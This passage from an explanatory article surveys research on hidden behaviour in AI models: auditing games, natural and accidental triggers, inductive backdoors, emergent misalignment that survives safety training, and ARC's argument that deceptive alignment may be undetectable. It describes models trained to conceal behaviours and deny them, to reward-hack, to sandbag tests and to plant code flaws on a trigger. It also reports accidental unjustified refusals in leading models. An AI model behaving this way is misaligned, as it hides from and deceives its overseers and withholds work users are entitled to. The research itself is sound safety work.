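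A test of whether an attacker could evade the method was encouraging but narrow. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from those of the clean reference. The mildest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first place to ninth or thirty-first, depending on the prompts used for the penalty, but the trigger then worked less than half the time. Stronger penalties mostly hid the backdoor better and damaged it more. The researchers also tried the ideas behind Microsoft's scanner on this model and found only weak signs that it had memorised its poisoned examples, so it makes sense for a defender to use both methods.

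### Auditing games

A hidden aim may have no specific trigger. A model that secretly favours one country might show a slight bias in many conversations that is not obvious in any one of them. Researchers study such aims with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and others try to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in March 2025. They had trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training measured success, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game in 2025, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly in tests.

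People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, playing a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Another was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

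The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the rest on 40,000 documents describing made-up evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. The models tended to confess when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. Some models learned to imitate replies from which another model had removed the confession. Others were trained with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

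The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the implanted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many different texts, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Tools for inspecting or altering the target's activations did less well. One that was meant to make the target more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the target began to admit to things it had not been trained to do.

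One of the main findings of Sheshadri and colleagues is a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool may produce good evidence when tested alone but still not help the agent. The agent never used the simple version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes the agent got the right clue but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool showed that the model's activations involved the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

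When a tool helped, it often did so by giving the agent ideas for what to ask. An agent that could only chat with the suspect model rarely discovered its favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. One tool made the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent with this tool followed up on that clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

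How a behaviour was implanted made a large difference to how often it was found. Models that had learned from documents and then imitated cleaned-up replies were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across the tools. The hardest were those that had learned from demonstrations and then gone through KTO, with an average of 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools made the agent less successful than chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a model trained on descriptions of its behaviour is easier to audit because it describes that behaviour more readily.

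6,000 conversations and some further training were enough to hide the behaviour from this investigator most of the time. A stronger agent might do considerably better, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have overtaken. But the scoring was generous, since an auditor who gives a company ten suspicions, nine of them false, leaves it with a lot of work.

### Tests with an answer key

In nearly all of these tests, somebody implanted the behaviour and knew what it was. This made it possible to score the detectors, but it also affected which behaviours they faced. TrojAI's evaluators left out models whose triggers didn't work reliably, and Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their models showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. A behaviour deliberately trained into a model with brief fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues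 cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model's activations, and warn that aims which emerge more diffusely could be harder to detect.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two models in which they had implanted nothing, looking for political censorship in released versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese model families. Prompts on politically sensitive topics stood out by 5.0 standard deviations in Qwen and only 0.85 in DeepSeek. The researchers say they can't use the comparison to distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of the later stages of training. Without a known answer to check against, it is also hard to tell whether DeepSeek's low score means there was little to find or the method missed it.

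## Hidden behaviour that arises with no attacker

If the bank trains its own loan program on honest data, nobody has planted anything in it, but the program may still change its answer when some irrelevant detail appears in an application. That detail would work much like Snoogle's trigger, except that nobody chose it and perhaps nobody knows about it.

### Triggers in ordinary classifiers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 image and language models trained in the standard way on clean data, and searched them for triggers of the 20 kinds that attackers had planted in earlier experiments. They found 315 natural trojans, or triggers that nobody had planted, with at least one in every model. In one well-known image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made the model assign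 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs to a single class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that judged film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of test reviews.

A natural trojan differs from most adversarial examples because one fixed change works on most inputs. The change may also be plainly visible, as long as a person would still give the original answer. This is why making a model robust to tiny changes does little to remove natural trojans. Scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315. Tao and colleagues attribute natural trojans mainly to the composition of the training data, and report that further training designed for the purpose can remove the ones they studied with less than a 2% loss of accuracy.

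No key protects these triggers, so anyone with the model can run the same search for them. An attacker can exploit them without having tampered with the training, and a defender can look for them too.

### The clean models that fooled TrojAI's detectors

Reese and colleagues investigated whether the clean models that caused false alarms in their programme contained something like a trigger. They selected the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors, one per team, had wrongly flagged. Over the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models qualified, or about 7%. The share in a single round ranged from 1% to 14%.

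To find out what the candidates had in common, the evaluators compared their training settings with those of 10,000 equally sized random groups of models. In some rounds, the candidates had gone through stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In one round of text models, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. But neither pattern held in every round. The grocery reviews may have created natural trojans, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on that dataset.

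A more direct test used road-sign classifiers. The evaluators searched both clean and backdoored models for a patch that would make them misread a sign, and repeated each search five times from different starting points. Large patches worked on nearly every model, but a large patch can become the main object in the picture. Patches covering 5 to 15% of the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, were more informative.

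In backdoored models, some of these small patches worked more than 80% of the time, and many of those were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the search began from a type of sign that had a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches led to the same wrong answer as that trigger. Apart from the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models looked much the same, and no small patch in either worked more than 80% of the time. The planted triggers worked almost always. Random noise on a small patch rarely worked even 10% of the time, so the search was finding something specific to each model.

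Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans exist, are weaker than planted ones, and did not seem to distort the programme's scores. *DECK* (2022) presents a defence against triggers that alter the whole image. It reports that clean models in the same competitions had so many natural triggers of this kind that they were indistinguishable from backdoored ones. Both could be right, since a whole-image trigger such as a photo filter changes far more of the picture than a patch does, and the patch test covered only one round.

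The patch in Tao and colleagues' classifier was also much stronger than the small ones in the road sign models. The road sign models had some training against adversarial attacks, which may explain part of the difference. Tao and colleagues may also have chosen a striking example. Either way, natural trojans seem to vary a lot in strength between models.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A natural trojan can also be an ordinary object. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. If an army built a pitch on its base, the classifier might label the base a school.

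To look for such shortcuts, they take one class of picture and compare the model's error rates when some incidental property is present and when it is absent. Their score is

S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p and p′ are the two error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures in the two groups, and p* is the error rate of both groups together. They tried this on a classifier trained on a collection of over a million satellite images, using the time of day, the month, the cloud cover and the location as the incidental properties. For military facilities, pictures from between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from all others by a score of 14.3, ignoring the sign. Chance would almost never produce such a score, even though the evaluators reported the largest of many comparisons.

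But a high score shows that a difference is real without showing how big it is, because the score also depends on the number of pictures. Error rates of 30% and 40% give a score of 4.7 with 1,000 pictures in each group and 14.8 with 10,000. The method also assumes that the properties vary independently. If satellites pass over different regions at different hours, a difference between regions may look like an effect of the hour.

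The programme did much less work on natural trojans in large language models. Its chapter on them examined only models with planted triggers, and measured how much weight the models gave to each word of a prompt. A model with the trigger "thick" gave that word more weight than a clean model or a model with the trigger "seriously" did, but the test used only five prompts for each trigger. Reese and colleagues offer this as groundwork for a similar study of natural trojans, which they expect to be harder to detect than planted ones.

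### Directions that a classifier already has

Eggen and colleagues argue that every trained classifier contains directions in its activations that could serve as a backdoor, so an attacker only has to find one. A network that can distinguish ships from trucks has to represent them differently somewhere. Eggen and colleagues record a late layer's activations on pictures of both, then fit the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The direction at right angles to this boundary leads from "ship" to "truck". They then compute a faint pattern that, when added to a picture of a ship, moves the activations in that direction.

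Their attack also strengthens the network's response along the chosen direction. But they tried the same altered pictures on the original networks, which gives a rough measure of how much of the backdoor was there already. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes, the pattern worked on average 53% of the time in the original networks and 93% in the strengthened ones. Results for single pairs varied widely:

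| Network | Intended change | Original network | Strengthened network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% |
| Vision Transformer | Car to truck | 91% | 95% |
| ResNet18 | Ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet18 | One type of blood cell to another | 19% | 96% |
| Vision Transformer | The same two types of blood cell | 0% | 89% |

The direction exists in every network, but in many an attacker has to strengthen it before the trigger becomes reliable. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the successes in the original networks are what one would expect from adversarial examples. These networks had learned to recognise trucks, and the pattern exploits that ability rather than a learned rule connecting the pattern with trucks. The claim that backdoors "need not be planted, only identified" is therefore true mainly in the sense that an attacker can find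 ways to fool almost any classifier.

### Accidental triggers in language models

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that leading language models contain accidental triggers, which can switch the whole manner of a reply. They attribute these triggers to the way developers assemble the data for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The data come in separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. If the prompts in the coding chunk happen to be unusually formal, the model may learn to answer formal questions with code.

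When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Something about the form of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as if the message were a riddle.

Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search. It starts from a description of a misplaced behaviour and a long list of prompt attributes, such as being in Russian or requiring a yes-or-no answer. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five attributes each, and a second model scores the tested model's replies from 0 to 100 for how badly they go wrong. An attribute's weight in the next round is the sum of the scores of the highest-scoring prompts that had it, so the search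 concentrates on combinations that produce bad replies.

The researchers then counted how many of the 75 prompts the search returned for each model had produced the misplaced behaviour. For unjustified refusals, the figure was 100% in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% in Opus 4.5. For unjustified contradictions, it was 52% in Haiku 4.5 and 9% in Opus 4.5. These figures measure how often a deliberate search succeeded, and an ordinary user would see such replies far less often.

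However, when Murray and colleagues rephrased the prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to each version, the misplaced behaviour still appeared in tens of per cent of the replies in most of their experiments. The developers of one model, Tülu 3, have published all its training data, so the researchers could also trace many of its failures to particular patterns in the data. Some of these patterns survived the later stage of reinforcement learning.

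Checking every training example may not be enough to prevent such problems. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on behaviour appropriate in its own setting, then tested in a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. A developer who read the training examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove. On questions of gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31%. The researchers chose the settings to test whether models would confuse them, so the figures don't show how often such confusion happens by accident.

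### Behaviour that no training example showed

In an inductive backdoor, the trigger or the behaviour does not appear in the training data. The model arrives at it by generalising, so the data is a poor guide to what the model will do.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. The model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for that format, it took on Hitler's persona and gave misaligned answers on a broad range of subjects, well beyond what the 90 examples covered.

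The trigger can also generalise. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The training data linked fish with poison, and the model extended this link to other topics connected with the sea and to other kinds of bad advice.

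The researchers built that link into the recipes on purpose, but a real dataset could contain a similar one by accident. The rates are also low enough that a tester who asked the maritime question 20 times would have about a 40% chance of seeing no misaligned answer.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) gives a better idea of how far a trigger can spread. The researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when they saw signs that other AI agents were involved. They kept five kinds of sign out of the training data, including chatter between agents in log files. A model trained on a broad range of other signs still inserted flaws in 97.6% of tests with the unseen kinds by one measure, and in 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in 18.5% by the first measure. The broad dataset was also larger, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

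This backdoor was deliberate, but it responded to something close to the general idea of working with other agents, not just to the signs in its training data. A defender who had the poisoned examples and filtered out every sign they contained would therefore have missed most of the triggers.

### Training that removes the sign and leaves the behaviour

When developers notice bad behaviour, they usually train the model further to get rid of it. This can remove the behaviour from the situations they test but leave it in others.

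Dubiński and colleagues studied this using emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with ordinary helpful conversations. This seemed to work well on standard test questions. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

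The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the training data. The share of misaligned answers rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, so mixing in good examples had mostly changed which prompts produced misaligned answers.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the Python instruction produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, or about ten times in 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions, in each of three training runs). The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so a little of the behaviour had probably survived.

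A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look appropriate, such as telling the model that it is a malicious assistant. The model then tends to connect the behaviour with the instruction, and behaves better without it. But the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the model largely stopped calling itself Hitler when the instruction was absent. Those nine models still called themselves Hitler nearly every time when the instruction was present. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that a developer would be unlikely to recognise as dangerous.

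The case closest to real development comes from MacDiarmid and others, whose work Dubiński and colleagues summarise. Their models had learned to cheat on training tasks, scoring well without doing the work, and had become misaligned more generally. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, in which human preferences guide the rewards, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled chat, so a developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the training had worked. But up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

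Hidden behaviour can arise even if the model has no motive to conceal anything. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Training on examples of good behaviour in ordinary conversation corrects the general shift, but does little to change what the model does in contexts the examples never include.

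The remedies are still worth using. MacDiarmid and others found that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in their reinforcement learning, and Anthropic uses it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues also got better results when the training examples came from the model itself. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the exact training instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the model had generated its own examples, and 21.6% when another model had generated them. In a similar test on a different model, including written reasoning in the examples reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

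### Whether training can hide a behaviour as cryptography does

The fish trigger was hard to guess, but a tester who happened to mention the sea could still find it. A signature backdoor is much better hidden because no efficient search can activate it without the key. Under Kaneko's theorem, poisoned labels alone cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. This is the best available evidence on whether training by itself could produce a backdoor as well hidden as a signature backdoor.

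Let V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The theorem covers any efficient training procedure in which V affects only the labels of a set of examples S. The network design, the random numbers and everything else must be independent of V. Suppose that the finished model fails to misbehave on a share ε₁ of triggers and misbehaves on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Let B(M, x) = 1 if model M misbehaves on x. Now define

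h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

In words, train a model on the labelled examples, run it on x and see whether it misbehaves. This is an efficient way to predict V, and its error satisfies

Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

For example, if the model misses 10% of triggers and misfires on 4% of other inputs, the prediction is wrong at most 10% of the time. So a training procedure that installs V has also learned V, and a defender with a similar set of labelled examples can learn it too.

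The proof requires both error rates to be low, because a model that misbehaves on every input responds to every trigger without having learned which inputs are triggers.

A secret key doesn't get around this. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels, so the argument still applies. Kaneko also extends the result to preference data (records of which of two replies a person preferred), as long as an efficient procedure could have produced the poisoned preferences from labelled examples of V.

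### Why gradient descent misses such rules

In Kaneko's experiments, the attacker could install a rule about one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, but not a rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The second rule failed because gradient descent follows small improvements, and here there are almost none until the guess at the weights is exactly right. If even one weight is wrong, the guess generally agrees with the true rule only about half the time, which is no better than a random guess. The bank had the same problem when it searched for a valid signature.

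This matters for models with no attacker, because developers also use gradient descent to train on data that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who wrote 10,000 triggering examples for the purpose could not get a model to learn a rule of this kind, so it seems unlikely that a model would learn one in an ordinary training run.

For the easier rule, the attacker's and defender's accuracy rose together as the number of triggering examples grew. The ranges below cover four language models, and 50% is chance:

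| Triggering examples | Attacker, one position | Defender, one position | Both, all 16 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 48–51% |

The defender's models answered yes or no about each input, whereas the attacker's produced a hostile reply, so the defender was not just repeating the attacker's training. For the triggers made up of one to ten strings, Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to get below 5% error, trying from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. With correct labels, the attacker and defender typically needed the same number or were one step apart.

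Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use subtler triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern in word choice. Designing these attacks to get past particular detectors didn't make their rules any harder to learn for a defender who had labelled examples.

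### What the theorem leaves out

Rebuilding the rule is of limited use. A defender who has the model and would recognise the bad behaviour can already test any input by running the model on it, and the procedure h_S does the same thing with a copy. The defender's difficulty is usually that they have no triggering input to test.

A defender could work out a five-token password by comparing a few triggering texts, but without any there are far too many candidates to try. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns only rebuilding the rule. It does not cover how hard it is to notice that the model has a backdoor, to find a single trigger or to remove the behaviour.

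The theorem also doesn't cover secrets that enter by other routes, such as the cosine backdoor's rigged random numbers or the edited weights of the signature and transformer backdoors. An attacker could also choose the poisoned inputs to suit a secret, so that the inputs as well as the labels carry information about it. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness in this way.

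With no attacker, nobody has a secret to bring in by any of these routes. But the defender in the theorem needs a set of examples labelled according to the trigger rule, and no such set exists here. In the recipe experiment, the training data showed how to cook various dishes, and no label marked any input as one where the model should give bad advice about making money. The developer has every training example and can train a second model on them, but that model would also have an unknown trigger.

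The second model might not even have the same trigger. Dubiński and colleagues gave the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" to their inoculated models, which differed only in their random training seed. Some models never called themselves Hitler after this instruction, and others did so up to 90% of the time. The training data therefore did not fully determine what triggered the behaviour. Part of the rule came from random numbers, as in the cosine backdoor, but here nobody had chosen them to hide anything.

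Honest random numbers can also create weaknesses as hard to find as planted ones. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, almost every honestly generated first layer has pairs of colliding inputs, and finding one means solving a hard lattice problem. Ordinary training has no shortcut to these pairs either. If training came to rely on such a pair, it would probably provide an efficient way to find collisions, which the assumed hardness of the lattice problem rules out.

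## From undetectable backdoors to undetectable motives

An accidental trigger can exist in a model that has no purpose in hiding it. A deceptively aligned model does have a purpose. It has bad aims, and it behaves well for as long as it expects its developers to correct anything else. The undetectability theorems suggest an argument that nobody could reliably tell such a model from a good one:

1. Some models hide behaviour that no efficient inspection of the finished model can reveal.
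2. A model that acquired bad motives in training could be one of them.
3. The people who check a model can only inspect the finished product.

If all three are true, confirming that a model has good motives may be infeasible, even if giving it good motives is feasible. The conclusion is tentative because the argument claims only that a model's bad motives could be this well hidden, not that they would be.

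### The correspondence behind the argument

ARC matches the parts of a backdoor attack with the parts of deceptive alignment:

| Backdoor attack | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model, which goes on behaving well outside training |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Defection trigger, a clue that the model has left its training environment |
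| Attacker | The training process |

In the runtime detection game, Snoogle chose the original program as well as the backdoored one. Nobody would choose a robustly aligned model to make detection hard, but ARC allows for this as a worst-case assumption because developers may not know much about what such a model would be like.

ARC draws four conclusions:

1. Static detection of deceptive alignment is infeasible under worst-case assumptions.
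2. Runtime detection may be possible in practice with regularisation, which means pulling a model towards more normal behaviour. So may changing the model so that it is no longer deceptive. Both depend on the method of regularisation.
3. Runtime detection is also infeasible under worst-case assumptions.
4. Information about how a model was trained could perhaps make runtime detection feasible even then.

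The more hopeful conclusion about regularisation comes from the defence in which the bank trains copies of a program and takes a vote. That defence works if the original and backdoored programs disagree rarely enough, and ARC gives a reason to expect this of a deceptive model. Suppose a network with a billion weights trains on about a billion examples. If its deception showed on one training input in a million, about 1,000 examples would penalise it, and training would probably remove it. Any deception that survives should therefore be much rarer than that in training, which is roughly rare enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to win under the theorem.

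ARC doubts that the defence would carry over. The copies avoid learning the backdoor because the trigger is a random input that their training examples probably miss. A defection trigger instead depends on the model's reasoning about its situation. A copy trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original, in which case 200 copies could all vote for the wrong answer. Other kinds of regularisation may have the same problem. Many regularisers favour general strategies, and pursuing a long-term aim by whatever means work could be more general than a collection of separate good habits.

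To make the game more realistic, ARC suggests requiring the original program to come from a dataset, limiting the attacker's computing power, or letting the defender see the attacker's computation. Another variant would let the attacker choose the trigger, provided it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This variant is closer to the case of a model that waits for a good opportunity.

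### Existing models and typical models

The theorems show that models with undetectable behaviour exist if certain cryptographic problems are hard. They don't show that such models are common, or that ordinary training ever produces one with a bad motive.

*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, a short essay built around a proof, separates three problems that are easy to confuse. Worst-case detection means determining, for any given network, whether some input produces a bad output. Inserted-backdoor detection, which Goldwasser and colleagues studied, involves an attacker who tampers with a distribution of models. Average-case detection has no attacker. A training procedure produces some models with a backdoor and some without, and the task is to tell which are which.

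The essay proves that worst-case detection is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof hides a logic puzzle in a network with one hidden layer. In the puzzle, each variable is true (+1) or false (−1), and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. No known efficient method solves every puzzle of this kind. For each variable x, the network computes

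g(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 2σ(x − 1) − 2σ(−x − 1),

where σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The largest possible value of g is 1, and it occurs only at x = 1 and x = −1. For the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", the network subtracts

σ(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2).

This is 1 if all three conditions fail, and 0 for every other combination of +1s and −1s. With n variables, the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. If an output of n counts as bad, a detector that worked on every network would solve every puzzle.

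Training doesn't normally encode logic puzzles in networks, so this proof is weak evidence about real models. The theorem about the cosine network is stronger in one respect, because detection fails on typical networks produced by Snoogle's procedure, not just on a few contrived ones. But the procedure itself is contrived. A developer worried about motives faces the problem of average-case detection. The essay reports a conjecture that this problem is easy, but gives no argument for it.

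Networks with random weights offer some encouraging evidence. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, describes an algorithm that reads the weights of a simple kind of network and estimates its average output over random inputs. On average over random choices of weights, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy with less computation than running the network on many inputs would take. But trained weights are far from random, and according to the same article, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to handle their structure.

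Some networks typically have weaknesses that are hard to find. Almost every clean network of the kind Bogdanov and colleagues studied has colliding inputs. But a pair of colliding inputs isn't a motive, and nothing in those networks uses it.

### Hiding without a key

Snoogle's backdoors depend on a secret, which ordinary training doesn't have. Haralambiev has a critic raise this objection: "SGD is not a cryptographer" (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method). Kaneko's theorem supports the objection, because even an attacker who poisons labels can't teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

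Haralambiev hypothesizes in reply that training that rewards a model for justifying itself might turn a simple trigger into a complicated judgement, which might become as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The reason is that a transformer that writes out its reasoning before answering can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation, while one that answers at once can carry out only computations of limited depth.

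Haralambiev's experiment doesn't support that last step. The "fanatic", trained to justify its hostility, was hostile in reply to 94.9% of questions about losing weight and to none of the ordinary questions. For the "liar", trained without justifications, the figures were 97.4% and 5.4%. The fanatic was more selective, but a tester who asked it a single question about dieting would almost certainly have seen the hostility. The justifications made the motive harder for a probe to recognise, but they didn't make the trigger harder to find.

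In reply to the critic, ARC says training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. But a network can be opaque without cryptography, and most trained networks are still largely unreadable to the people who study them. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the example of GPT-5.6. Anyone can measure how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

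This opacity is much weaker than the kind in the theorems. A proof of undetectability covers every efficient method, including those nobody has invented. If nobody understands a network today, researchers might understand it next year with a better method. Without a key, bad motives are therefore unlikely to be hidden as securely as Snoogle's backdoors, but that doesn't mean anyone can detect them now.

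A deceptive model can also avoid correction without using cryptography. Gradient descent corrects a model only for what it does on training examples, so it can't correct bad behaviour that the model withholds whenever correction is possible. For the same reason, such a model is less likely to arise, because training doesn't reward the bad behaviour either. The behaviour would have to develop as a side effect of something training does reward, such as skill at working out what the evaluators want.

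### What a developer knows besides the weights

A bank that buys a program has only the finished model to inspect, but a company that trains its own can also keep the data, the code, the random numbers and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Certified random numbers would stop the cosine backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to get them:

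- The client supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- The company that does the training proves that it drew them correctly.
- A group of servers generates them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol, which works if at least one server is honest.

In a simple coin-flipping protocol, each server commits to a string of random bits before seeing the other servers' strings. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them position by position, writing 1 where an odd number of strings have a 1 and 0 everywhere else. If at least one server picked its string at random, the result is random, whatever the other servers chose.

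The first layer of the network that Collins and colleagues built, with 64 inputs and 1,200 features, has 76,800 weights. If the bank had supplied the random seed and fixed the method for turning it into weights, it could have regenerated all of them and compared them with Snoogle's. For larger models, Goldwasser and colleagues say that proving that training followed the agreed procedure takes considerably more work than the training itself. The more serious limit, in their view, is that certification requires a client that knows exactly what training it wants and is buying only computing power. A bank that also relies on Snoogle's expertise to design the training has no agreed procedure to check against.

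Certification is also designed to protect against an attacker. If ordinary training on honestly generated random numbers can produce a bad motive, a certificate would show only that the motive arose without tampering.

A full record of training might make hidden motives easier to find. ARC compares such a record to the key in the construction for circuits, which would have revealed Snoogle's backdoor. Jacob Hilton of ARC therefore suggests examining the training data and the model during training to see when the unwanted behaviour arises.

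To find where a bad motive first appeared by searching training checkpoints, a developer needs a test that recognises the motive in a checkpoint, and the developer lacks that test. With one, the search would be short. The network at the start of training has random weights and presumably no motives, so it provides a clean point of comparison. The developer could then search 1,000 checkpoints by testing about ten of them, halving the range each time, provided that the motive didn't come and go.

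Outsiders are worse off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they may have no checkpoint known to be clean. It also notes that no generally valid method connects a suspicious pattern in the weights with a policy the model follows, so reading weights is not like reviewing code. Even a certified model may be part of an unsafe system if someone has tampered with the documents, tools or start-up files it uses.

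A record of training also does not explain the resulting network. The ARC researcher illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the whole network. They fit in a few pages, but a reader could learn almost nothing from them about why AlphaZero makes a particular move.

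ARC plans to build the explanation during training. Whenever training adds structure to the network, a second process would record it in a form that helps predict the model's behaviour. Developers would use these predictions to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower the estimate. The researcher argues that cryptography makes it hopeless to take a model's finished weights and extract everything it has learned, but that it may be possible to collect each fact as the model learns it.

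The estimates are meant to be "mechanistic", which means they are made without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. The researcher's example uses the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and applies the known scores only to the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The distinction matters for deceptive alignment because a deceptive model's behaviour in tests is a misleading sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

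ARC has not shown that this works for trained networks. Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second, which Christiano puts below even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Christiano estimates the overall chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a post by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, a sceptic argues that a search for simple explanations might not single out deception, because deception may not affect performance in training or make the explanation any simpler. ARC's later answer, which depends on the second bet, is that one explanation, about as large as the network, should account for all of its learned structure,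 so nobody would need to decide in advance which behaviours to explain.

### A signed message

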